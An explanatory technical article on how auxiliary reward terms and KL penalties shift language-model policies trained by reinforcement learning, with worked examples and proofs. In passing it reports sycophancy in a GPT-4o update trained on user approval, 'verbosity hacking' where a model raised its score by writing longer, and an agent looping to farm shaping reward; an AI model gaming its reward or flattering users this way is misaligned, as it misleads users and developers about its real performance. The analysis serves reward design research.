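# How much an auxiliary reward term can shift a trained policy away from its primary objective

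## Rewards made of several terms

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions, giving each a numerical score, and making the system more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. The score is called the reward, and the rule that gives each possible action a probability is called the policy. When the system is a language model, an action is usually a complete written answer to a prompt, and the policy is the model itself, since it assigns a probability to every answer it could write. Developers usually add auxiliary terms to the primary reward, which is the score for the task. These terms are secondary scores and penalties for such things as length, layout, safety or user approval. Each can change what the trained model does, sometimes at the expense of the task.

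*MAGE* (2026) uses a typical reward of this kind for language-model agents that play games and carry out tasks. An agent gains 10 points for a win, loses 10 for a defeat, and gets 0 if the episode has no clear result. It loses 0.5 for an invalid action. A length penalty begins when a response exceeds half the permitted length and rises linearly to 1 at the limit. Because a win scores 20 points more than a defeat, shorter responses could not make a defeat score higher than a win. Among episodes that all end in a win, however, only the penalties differ, and training will respond to them.

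### Where the primary reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model's score is then the reward for training the language model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert contrasts this with classical reinforcement learning, where an agent collects rewards as it moves through a changing environment. In RLHF, a learned model replaces the environment's reward, and the whole answer usually receives one score. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse if training optimises it hard enough. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

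For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so training does not need a model of human taste. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20 and writes out its working and a final number. A short script extracts that number, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match. For code, the script runs the submitted function on inputs whose correct outputs are known. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and since 2025 it has been the usual way to train models that reason at length before answering. A program cannot check in the same way whether a model has explained opportunity cost clearly, so developers of general-purpose assistants use both kinds of reward.

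### The combined objective

Training of either kind normally starts from a model that already writes competent text. Developers keep a frozen copy of it, the reference policy π_ref, and measure how far training has carried the new policy π away from the copy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The sum runs over all possible answers y to a prompt. Suppose there are only two, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. Exchanging the two policies in the formula gives 0.511, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, though people in the field often call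 it one.

Lambert explains that the divergence in this direction is especially high when the new policy puts a lot of probability on answers that the reference policy hardly ever gives. If the probability of the first answer had risen from 0.01 to 0.5, the divergence would have been about 1.6 nats. That is more than four times as much as in the first case, even though the probability would have changed by 49 percentage points instead of 40.

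With r for the primary reward and u for the auxiliary score, the training objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[ r(y) + λ·u(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E stands for the average over the policy's own answers, and the whole expression is averaged over prompts. The coefficient λ sets how many points of r one point of u is worth. For a penalty, u is negative. The coefficient β is the price, in reward, of each nat of divergence. Setting λ to zero and training in the same way gives the primary-only policy, π_0; with the auxiliary term in place the best policy is π_λ. The effect of the term is the difference between these two. The difference between π_λ and π_ref is another matter, because training on r alone would also have changed the model.

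Rewards used in practice often have more than one auxiliary term. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) writes the reward as a weighted sum of correctness, length and format. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on its reasoning model, DeepSeek gave accuracy and format equal weight and later added a score for keeping to one language.

A length term is the most common addition to a correctness reward. In the simplest version, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses, a correct answer receives 1 minus a small factor times its length, and a wrong answer receives 0. Format terms give a bonus for laying out an answer as instructed, such as putting the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the result inside another. This bonus may be unnecessary. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, reports that models trained on accuracy alone can quickly pick up the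 desired format, given a well-written prompt for it. In that case π_0 already has the behaviour, so adding the term changes the policy little.

Safety scores tend to come from a separate reward model. DeepSeek trained one on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It then sorted general prompts into a safety set and a helpfulness set and applied only the matching reward model to each, so no single answer's reward included both scores. The two rewards could still conflict, since both train the same network.

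Rewards can also include a term for user approval. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people and had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published afterwards, says the company chooses reward signals by considering, among other things, correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. It attributes the model's final behaviour to the set of signals and their relative weighting.

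The KL penalty is itself a secondary term, since it is unrelated to solving the task and somebody must choose its coefficient, β. Unlike u, which depends only on the answer, it also depends on the policy's probabilities, and it counteracts every other term, including the primary reward. A larger β therefore reduces the effects of both r and λu.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the standard KL penalty with a general-quality score from a reward model, in training that starts directly from a raw base model. The paper describes the penalty as inapplicable to such a model and uses the score to keep the policy from drifting into poor text.

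Like other auxiliary terms, the KL penalty can reduce the primary reward. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert says that when he and his colleagues trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they settled on no penalty (β = 0). He adds that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large models from 2026, also omit it. DeepSeek-R1 used a penalty with β = 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. When β is zero, nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point, and how far it moves depends on the length and details of the training run.

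### What "shift" can mean

An auxiliary term can shift a policy in three senses. It can change the probabilities of individual answers, which the KL divergence between π_λ and π_0 measures. It can cause a behaviour shift, where the model does some particular thing more or less often, such as answering briefly or refusing. Or it can cause a primary loss, which is a fall in the average of r. People easily confuse these, and a large value of one is weak evidence about another.

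A prompt asks for 7 × 8, and the model has two possible answers, a bare "56" and a longer one that shows the working and ends in 56. Both are correct, so each gets r = 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Training on r alone leaves the policy unchanged, because the answers score equally and any movement would incur a KL penalty. Suppose training then adds a brevity bonus of λu = 0.2 for the short answer, with β = 0.1. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of its total reward divided by β. The short answer therefore becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the long one, and its probability rises 38 percentage points, from 50% to 88%. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.33 nats, but its average primary reward stays at 1.

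If the short answer in the example is instead slightly worse, with r = 0.9, the primary-only policy gives it 27% of the time and the policy with the bonus gives it 73% of the time, a behaviour shift of 46 points. The coefficient is the same as before and the behaviour shift is similar in size, but the average of r now falls from 0.973 to 0.927, a primary loss of about 0.05. The loss depends on whether the answers that u favours score lower on r.

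How much behaviour appears to shift also depends on what one counts. If training moves probability from one answer to 7 × 8 to another, and both are in English, the share of English answers stays the same. No behaviour can change in frequency unless some probabilities change, but probabilities can change greatly without affecting the monitored behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for a "Nerdy" style also made a model mention goblins and gremlins more often in its metaphors. The company began counting these words only after users complained about the model's manner.

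The primary loss can even be negative. The KL penalty keeps π_0 from reaching the highest possible r, so an auxiliary term that favours the same answers as r will push the policy further towards them. Counting the KL penalty as part of the primary objective rules out a negative loss, because π_0 is by definition the best policy for r minus that penalty. Measured this way, the first version of the 7 × 8 example has a small loss after all, because leaving the reference policy incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.03.

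### Guidance, second goals and faulty primary rewards

Whether a shift is a fault depends on why the developer added the term. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026), on training models to reason about emotions, gives a weight of 0.1 to a score for using the field's vocabulary and calls it a "gentle stylistic nudge". The term was meant as guidance, and the developers were already wary of answers stuffed with keywords. If the trained model had given up a correct reading of someone's feelings to fit in more of the right words, the term would have failed at its purpose.

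*Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, also uses a figure of 0.1, but for a different purpose. In early runs the model had mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one answer. To change this, Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and gave a bonus of 0.1 when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. *Magistral* reports that this worked and that reasoning performance was maintained. DeepSeek-R1's language score, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, had the same aim, but performance was slightly lower with the term than without it. DeepSeek kept the term because people find the output more readable. Here the auxiliary term represents a second goal, and the developer accepts some loss on the primary one. A reader can't tell from the coefficient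 alone which kind of term it belongs to. A better test is whether the developer would keep the term after learning that it lowers r.

For reasoning and agent tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) combines a reward for the outcome with a length penalty and a language score. For an experimental variant called Speciale, DeepSeek reduced the length penalty to see what longer reasoning could achieve. Speciale performed better than the main model, with gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But this gain does not isolate the effect of the length penalty, because Speciale was also trained only on reasoning data and used additional data and a reward method for mathematical proofs.

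All this assumes that r measures the task well. When it doesn't, which is often, an auxiliary term may be there to correct it. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions and compared runs with and without a reward for staying near the length of a reference text, which averaged 97 tokens (words or pieces of words). With the length reward, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.6 on the project's benchmark and wrote 97 tokens on average. Without it, in a preliminary run, the model scored 67.0 and averaged 149 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5 with the length reward and 54.4 without it.

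Scores on the primary objective were 11 to 18 points lower with the length term. The paper attributes the extra points scored without the term to "verbosity hacking", meaning that the model had learned to raise its score by writing more, rather than counting their loss as real harm to the primary objective. This is probably right for at least some of those points, but the figures cannot separate points that longer answers earned through a weakness in the scoring from any that they earned by being better instructions. Separating them would require a measure of quality that does not itself respond to length.

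The drift can also be towards shorter answers. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), on models that handle images as well as text, reports that answers became steadily shorter during training, often making them less correct, even as the accuracy reward improved. These runs had no length term, and one was added later to stop the decline. Someone who compared a model from the earlier runs with its starting point would have found a marked shift towards short answers and might have attributed it to a length penalty. The shift was already in π_0, and was caused by the primary reward or by the way training optimised it.

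## When an added term changes the best policy and when it does not

Without a KL penalty, the objective is the average of r + λu, and the best policy puts all its probability on whatever scores highest. Some auxiliary terms leave the best policy unchanged however large λ is, while others can change it even when λ is barely above zero.

The exact results come from the general form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes many actions in a row. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and arrives in a new state s′. For language models, *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) treats the text written so far as the state and the next token as the action. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. With γ = 0.99, a point received 100 steps from now is worth about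 0.37 points today, and a point at every step forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 100 points. The best policy is the one with the highest discounted total.

### Terms that cancel out

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), when the agent also received a reward for making progress, it rode in circles, repeatedly collecting that reward, and did not go to the goal.

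A simplified version shows how moving back and forth can earn more than reaching the goal. A rider starts 10 metres from the goal and moves one metre per step, earning 1 point for each metre gained and losing none for each metre lost. With γ = 0.99, riding straight to the goal earns 9.6 points in progress rewards, whereas moving one metre forward and one metre back forever earns about 50. Adding a 20-point reward for reaching the goal would still leave the direct route with the lower total.

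In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of added reward that cannot have this effect. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the primary reward. This is potential-based shaping. Over T steps, from s₀ to s_T, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})]

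The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the next contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to every potential between the start and the end, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on forever and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. The shaping term then adds the same total, −Φ(s₀), to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies does not change. Multiplying the shaping term by any λ only multiplies that constant.

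For the rider, the potential is −10 at the start. Moving to 9 metres earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and moving back earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.90. After discounting, the round trip earns 0.199 points, the same as standing still for two steps. Over unlimited time, every route earns a total of 10 points, whether or not it reaches the goal. Bahrpeyma notes that single steps around a loop can earn something, as the first one does here, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

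The same result follows from action values, where Q(s, a) is the highest discounted total an agent can get by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) states that shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s. This leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. If the potential also depends on the action, the ranking can change, so the agent has to add the potential back when choosing an action.

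When episodes end, potential-based shaping needs an extra condition to leave the best policy unchanged. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but nothing subtracts the potential added by the last step. The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the episode finished, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies it as the quantity that can change the best policy. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

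*PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on automated circuit design, shows how easy this condition is to miss. Its proof compares placement sequences that share a starting state and an end state, and concludes that shaping preserves the best policy. But in its application, different sequences end in different layouts, and the paper notes that the added total depends on the final layout. Unless all the final layouts have equal potential, the term can favour one over another, which the proof does not rule out.

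The condition also explains why potential-based shaping is of little use for controlling how a language model writes. Suppose Φ measures the brevity of the text so far. If the finished text keeps its potential, the shaping term gives short answers more reward than long ones, which makes it an ordinary length bonus. If every finished text has a potential of zero, the term gives all answers to a prompt the same total, so it no longer favors short ones. With a length, format or language score that differs between finished answers, there is therefore no guarantee that the best policy stays the same, and developers who add such a score usually want the answers to change.

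Potential-based shaping can change the speed of learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts from different action-value estimates. Good starting estimates speed up learning without changing the task. Bahrpeyma limits this equivalence to learners that store a separate value for each state and action. Bahrpeyma also reports that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved results in training with neural networks, although in theory it should make no difference.

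Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: if a designer knows nothing about how actions lead to new states, potential-based terms are the only ones certain to preserve the best policy, apart from rescaling the reward. A term of another form may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task, depending on the size of the term and on how much better the best action is than the alternatives.

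### A limit on the primary loss

The loss of primary reward has an upper limit, whatever form the added term takes. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) prove this for a penalty in *IncentRL* and describe the argument as standard. The same steps work for a bonus. Let the auxiliary score u lie between 0 and C at every step, and let R(π) and U(π) be the average discounted totals of primary reward and of u under a policy π.

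1. By definition, π_λ is the best policy for the combined reward, so it does at least as well on it as π_0 does: R(π_λ) + λU(π_λ) ≥ R(π_0) + λU(π_0).
2. Moving terms across gives R(π_0) − R(π_λ) ≤ λ[U(π_λ) − U(π_0)]. The left side is the primary loss.
3. A policy that gets u = 0 at every step has a total of 0, and one that gets u = C at every step has a total of C + γC + γ²C + … = C/(1 − γ). The difference between two such totals is therefore at most C/(1 − γ).

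Since π_0 is the best policy for r, the loss cannot be negative, and so

0 ≤ R(π_0) − R(π_λ) ≤ λC/(1 − γ)

When a language model receives one score for a complete answer, the answer counts as a single action. There are no later steps to discount, so γ does not apply and the limit on lost primary reward is λC. Mistral's 0.1 bonus for keeping to one language could therefore reduce the best policy's primary reward by at most 0.1 points per answer. For tasks without discounting that last at most T steps, the limit is λCT.

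The proof holds whatever u measures, so the result is general but often loose. With γ = 0.99, a score between 0 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.01, the limit on lost task reward is 0.01 × 100 = 1 point. If the task gives 1 point for success and 0 otherwise, this limit does not rule out an agent that fails every time.

The inequality in step 2 limits the primary loss to λ times the amount by which u rose, which is tighter than the general limit and may be more useful. Suppose a single-answer score with λ = 0.2 and C = 1 averages 0.5 under the primary-only policy and 0.8 under the policy with the term. The primary loss can then be at most 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, whereas the general limit is 0.2. A developer could estimate both averages by scoring samples from two training runs. But both limits hold exactly only for the best policies. If a trained policy falls short of the best combined score by ε, Wu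 and colleagues show that up to ε must be added to the general limit, and the same holds for the tighter one. They do not give a way to find ε for a real run.

### When the best policy stays the same

A limit on the loss leaves open whether the policy changes at all. For that, the relevant quantity is the action gap, which is how far the second-best action falls behind the best one in terms of primary reward. Suppose every state has a single best action a* under r. In each state, take the value Q₀(s, a*) and subtract the value of the best alternative. The smallest such difference across all states is the gap, Δ. Wu and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same if

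λC/(1 − γ) < Δ

Their proof is for penalties, and the version for bonuses is as follows. Call the left side B. Whatever an agent does from a given state onwards, the auxiliary term adds between 0 and B to its discounted total. The value of a* therefore cannot fall, and the value of any other action can rise by at most B. Since a* was ahead by at least Δ, it is still ahead by at least Δ − B, which is positive. This holds in every state, so always choosing a* is still the best policy, and the behaviour shift and the primary loss are both zero.

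The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Potential-based shaping can violate it, since the shaping terms can be as large as the designer likes, yet this shaping never changes the best policy. A large bonus that favours the actions r already favours also leaves the best policy unchanged. The condition is hard to check because Δ is a minimum over every state the agent could be in, and a single state with two actions of almost equal value makes Δ tiny. Wu and colleagues say the condition is not a practical certificate unless the gap and the range of the score are known.

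Wu and colleagues illustrate the change with a one-step choice. A designer wants the first of two outcomes to occur three-quarters of the time and the second one-quarter. One action, here called the preferred action, produces exactly this mixture but earns r = 0. The other, the rewarded action, always produces the second outcome and earns r = 1. The auxiliary term is a penalty equal to the KL divergence of an action's outcome distribution from the one the designer wants. (The KL penalty in language-model training has the same formula but compares policies, not outcomes.) The penalty is 0 for the preferred action and ln(1/0.25) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386 for the rewarded one.

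The combined score is 0 for the preferred action and 1 − 1.386λ for the rewarded one. These scores are equal at λ = 1/ln 4 ≈ 0.721. The gap condition gives the same threshold, since the gap is 1 and the largest penalty is 1.386.

| λ | Best action | Primary reward | Primary loss | Limit on the loss (λC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rewarded | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | rewarded | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | rewarded | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
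| 0.75 | preferred | 0 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 1.00 | preferred | 0 | 1 | 1.39 |

Raising the coefficient from 0.25 to 0.75 takes the agent from losing no primary reward to losing all it could have earned, with no intermediate loss at the values between. Just above the threshold, the loss of 1 is almost equal to the limit, so no smaller limit could hold for all tasks with the same λ and C. Raising the coefficient beyond 0.75 has no further effect. Wu and colleagues also prove more generally that, as λ grows toward infinity, the best policy's total penalty approaches the lowest achievable, and primary reward only decides between policies with equal total penalties.

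The total penalty includes future steps, so the action with the smallest immediate penalty may be the wrong choice even for an agent whose only objective is to minimize the total. In another example from Wu and colleagues, one action incurs no penalty now but leads to a penalty of 1 at every later step, while the alternative incurs a penalty of 1 now and none afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 9 and 1.

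### A small penalty that helped training

Wu and colleagues also trained agents on MiniGrid DoorKey-8x8, a small grid world where the agent has to get a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The auxiliary term was a penalty that grew with the agent's straight-line distance from the goal, with a coefficient of 0.01. After two million training steps, agents with the penalty succeeded 98% of the time and took 29 steps per episode, compared with 90.5% and 75 steps for agents without it. These results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

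This doesn't contradict the proof that the primary loss cannot be negative, because that proof is about the best possible policies. Agents that fail almost one time in ten have not found the best policy for r, and a term that speeds up learning can improve their primary reward even if it would slightly lower a perfect agent's. The general limit is too loose to be useful here. The penalty approaches 6.91 far from the goal, so with γ = 0.99 the limit would be 6.9 points, while success earns only 1 point.

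The authors call the comparison descriptive and do not claim statistical significance. They do not report results for individual runs, and a single run without the penalty that finished 22.5 points lower would produce the whole difference in success. It is unclear from the records which version of the code produced the results, or whether the average episode length includes failed episodes.

The experiment also does not show why the penalty helped. It compared the penalty only with no penalty, so the benefit could have come from information about where the goal was, from the particular formula, or from simply penalizing every step. The last is possible because the penalty is still 2.76 at the goal. An agent therefore loses at least 0.028 points per step wherever it is, so it loses fewer by finishing early. Wu and colleagues have designed a study with six versions of the reward to separate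 these explanations, but it has no results yet.

They also searched for a good coefficient by training agents with different values and favouring the values that led to more success. The average value tried fell from 0.106 in the first round to 0.017 in the fourth. This fits the idea that a large distance penalty hinders the agent, since fetching a key or going round a wall can mean moving away from the goal. The evidence is weak, though, because they did not compare the search with a simpler one that used the same amount of compute or test the chosen values separately.

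### Ties and near-ties

The gap condition cannot guarantee that the best policy stays the same when two actions are equally good for r, because the gap is then zero. Wu and colleagues give an example with two actions that both earn r = 1 but have penalties of 0.29 and 1.39. At λ = 0, either action or any mix of the two is optimal. Any λ above zero makes the action with the lower penalty the only optimal choice, without reducing the primary reward.

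By Xu's tie-breaker proposition, if two actions a₁ and a₂ are both best in some state, then for any ε > 0 there is another reward function, nowhere more than ε away from the original, under which a₂ is strictly better than a₁. Xu proves this by raising the value of a₂ by ε/(1 + γ), leaving the other tied actions alone, and calculating which reward would produce these values. The reward for an action equals its value minus γ times the best value available in the next state. Both values change by at most ε/(1 + γ), so the reward changes by at most (1 + γ) × ε/(1 + γ) = ε.

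The proposition is that at least one small change breaks the tie, but not every small change does. A bonus that both actions receive in full leaves them tied, as does a potential-based term. An auxiliary score decides between two equally good answers only if it differs between them.

Once an added term changes the best policy, the change can be large. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu considers a policy that divides its probability evenly among m tied actions. When a small change in the reward makes one of them the only best action, (m − 1)/m of the probability moves to that action. This is half for two actions and 90% for ten, however small the change in reward. The action values can move by no more than the change in reward divided by 1 − γ, and the paper's title refers to this difference between the policy and the values.

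A small coefficient therefore ensures that the policy loses little primary reward, but its behaviour can still change a lot. A policy can go from never doing something to always doing it while its primary reward barely changes, so a developer who watches only the primary score would not notice.

How often ties occur depends on the primary reward. Xu argues that they are common in language, where several words or phrases may continue a sentence equally well. Xu gives layout and length as examples. An answer may be equally correct as prose or structured data, and a short derivation may reach the same result as a long one. With a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, these ties are exact.

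The gap between right and wrong answers is still a full point in that case. As long as λC is less than 1, a correct answer always beats a wrong one, so the best policy answers correctly whenever it can. The auxiliary term only determines which correct answer the policy gives. With a length penalty, the best policy gives the shortest correct answer at any λ above zero, so lowering λ cannot make the answers only a little shorter.

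Because a learned reward model gives scores with many decimal places, two different texts almost never tie exactly, but near-ties matter. Suppose answer A scores δ higher than answer B on the primary reward, and B scores d higher than A on the auxiliary score. The choice switches from A to B when the auxiliary coefficient λ exceeds δ/d, and the switch lowers the primary reward by δ. The closer the two answers are on the primary reward, the smaller the coefficient needed to switch the choice and the less primary reward is lost.

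Suppose a model is asked for 7 × 8, and the primary reward r is 1 for an answer that shows its working and 0.99 for a bare "56". Without an auxiliary term, the best policy always shows its working. A brevity bonus of 0.02 raises the bare answer's total to 1.01, so the best policy never shows its working. The share of answers with working falls from 100% to 0%, while the primary reward falls by 0.01. That 0.01 might just be an error in the reward model, in which case nothing of value has been lost, but users will still see an entirely different style of answer.

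Xu suggests that a small format bonus can make a model's behaviour "snap" to the rewarded style, and uses the tie-breaker effect to explain why such changes can be abrupt. But the proposition only compares the best policies for two different rewards, so it cannot explain why behaviour changes suddenly partway through a training run whose reward stays the same. Training also moves a policy in many small updates, and may stop long before a very small bonus has had its full effect. With a KL penalty, the best policy changes gradually instead of jumping, and Xu proves a similar result for a bonus that rewards randomness. The perturbation experiments in *The Policy Cliff* test more directly how trained models respond.

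Ties also make it harder to measure how much the added term shifts behaviour. If many answers are equally good for r, there is no single primary-only policy to compare against. Two runs trained on r alone may settle on different styles, depending on where they started and which answers they sampled. A difference in style between one run with the term and one without it could therefore be due to chance, and several runs of each kind are needed to tell whether the term caused it.

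Even if the best policy switches answers abruptly on each prompt, its average behaviour over many prompts can appear to change smoothly. Suppose that on every prompt one answer is better on r by δ and the other is better by 1 on the auxiliary score, with δ spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the prompts. At λ = 0.1, the policy switches on the 10% of prompts where δ is below 0.1. It loses an average of 0.05 in r on those prompts, which is 0.005 averaged over all prompts. At λ = 0.2, the policy switches on twice as many prompts (20%), but the average loss over all prompts is four times as large (0.02) because δ is larger on the additional prompts.

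## How far the best policy moves under a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, a tiny bonus can switch the best policy from one answer to another. A KL penalty makes this change gradual, and an exact formula gives its size. The formula depends only on the auxiliary score, the ratio λ/β, and π_0, the best policy without the auxiliary reward.

### The best policy in closed form

The total reward is R = r + λu. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) includes the following short proof of which policy maximises E[R] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

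1. Define a candidate policy π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Rearranging this definition gives R(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·ln Z. Putting that into the objective makes π_ref cancel, which leaves β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).
3. The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best policy.

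Each answer thus keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The usual name for this is an exponential tilt. Setting λ to zero gives the primary-only policy, π_0(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". And because exp((r + λu)/β) is the product of exp(r/β) and exp(λu/β), the policy with the auxiliary term is

π_λ(y) ∝ π_0(y)·exp(λu(y)/β)

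The auxiliary term therefore tilts π_0, the policy that training on r alone would have produced. The reference policy and the primary reward affect the result only through π_0. For a given π_0, the tilt depends on λ and β only through their ratio, so λ = 0.1 with β = 0.1 tilts it exactly as much as λ = 0.01 with β = 0.01. The two settings still give different final models, because a smaller β concentrates π_0 more on answers with high r.

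In the near-tie from the previous section, a brevity bonus of 0.02 raised the share of bare "56" answers from 0% to 100%, even though that answer scored 0.01 lower on r. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, the same bonus raises the share only from 47.5% to 52.5%. With β = 0.001, the share rises from 0.005% to 99.995%, almost the same change as without the KL penalty.

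### A behaviour in 2% of answers

Suppose the primary-only policy ends 2% of its answers with a question, and u is 1 for those answers and 0 for the rest. The odds of ending with a question are then 1 to 49. The tilt multiplies the weight of each answer that ends with a question by exp(λ/β) and leaves the other weights unchanged, so it multiplies the odds by the same factor. For λ/β = 1, the factor is 2.7 and the share of answers ending with a question rises to 5.3%. For λ/β = 3, the factor is 20 and the share is 29%, and for λ/β = 5, the factor is 148 and the share is 75%.

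These ratios are not extreme. With β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek-R1 used, a coefficient of λ = 0.005 gives a ratio of 5. A penalty of the same size can change the share much less, since it can remove at most the original 2%. At λ/β = −3, the share falls to 0.1%.

The same calculation also gives the coefficient λ needed to reach a target rate. Raising the behaviour from 2% to 10% multiplies its odds by 5.4, from 1/49 to 1/9, so λ has to be β·ln 5.4, or about 1.7β.

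However, the starting rate has to be the rate on each prompt, because the policy chooses answers, not prompts. If the behaviour occurs in 4% of answers to half the prompts and never in answers to the rest, the average is 2%. At λ/β = 5, it rises to 86% on the first half and stays at zero on the second, so the overall share is 43%, not the 75% that a uniform 2% starting rate would give. If the model always does it on 2% of prompts and never on the others, no coefficient changes the rate.

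The tilt also preserves the relative probabilities that answers with the behaviour had in π_0, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out that under a correctness reward, two correct answers likewise keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference policy. They checked this kind of result in a toy problem with 100 actions in four blocks, two of them rewarded, and found that training with any KL penalty above zero kept both rewarded blocks in use.

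Xu gives a related reason for the penalty. When many policies are equally good for r, the penalty favours the one closest to the reference. π_0 is therefore unique, so there is a single policy to compare with, at least for the optimum.

### Why behaviours that nobody scored also move

Let f be any number one can read off an answer, such as its length, or 1 if it contains an apology and 0 if it doesn't. Differentiating the formula for π_λ gives

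d π_λ(y)/dλ = π_λ(y)·[u(y) − E(u)]/β

An answer gains probability if its u is above the current average and loses it otherwise. Multiplying by f(y) and adding up over all answers gives the response formula:

d E[f]/dλ = Cov(f, u)/β

The covariance, Cov(f, u), is the average of the product fu minus the product of the averages of f and u, with all averages taken under π_λ. It is positive when answers with high f also tend to have high u. With several prompts, one computes the covariance for each prompt and then averages the results.

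If f is the scored behaviour itself and occurs with probability p, the covariance is p(1 − p). This is 0.0196 at 2% and 0.25 at 50%, so the behaviour responds about 13 times faster to the coefficient at 50% than at 2%. That is why the shares of 5%, 29% and 75% rise slowly and then steeply. A developer who sees almost no effect from a small coefficient and multiplies it by five may therefore get far more than five times the shift.

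How much a behaviour that the reward doesn't score will shift depends on how often it occurs alongside the behaviour that is scored. Suppose the reward scores only a playful style, which appears in 2% of answers, and that 40% of playful answers mention animals, against 1% of the rest. Animals then appear in 1.8% of answers overall. At λ/β = 5, the playful style reaches 75% of answers. The tilt doesn't change how often animals appear within playful answers or within the rest, so their overall rate rises to 0.752 × 40% + 0.248 × 1%, or 30%. OpenAI's account of the goblins follows this pattern, although the numbers here are invented.

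Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version that holds for shifts of any size. They measure from the reference policy, but the same algebra works from π_0:

E_λ[f] − E_0[f] = Cov₀(f, exp(λu/β)) / E₀[exp(λu/β)]

The right side contains only averages under π_0, so in principle one could predict the shift from samples of the primary-only model before training with the auxiliary term. For small λ, the right side is close to λ·Cov₀(f, u)/β, so the shift is roughly proportional to λ.

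For larger λ, even the direction of the shift can change, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest values of u. Suppose half of all answers include a table. Answers without a table always have u = 0.2. Of those with one, a tenth have u = 1 and the rest have u = 0, for an average of 0.1. Tables score lower on average, and at λ/β = 1 their share falls from 50% to 49%. But their share rises to 61% at λ/β = 3 and to 85% at λ/β = 5, as the few tables with u = 1 receive more of the weight. Extrapolating from a run at λ/β = 1 would therefore predict the wrong direction for these larger values. Shapira and colleagues also construct a counterexample of this type.

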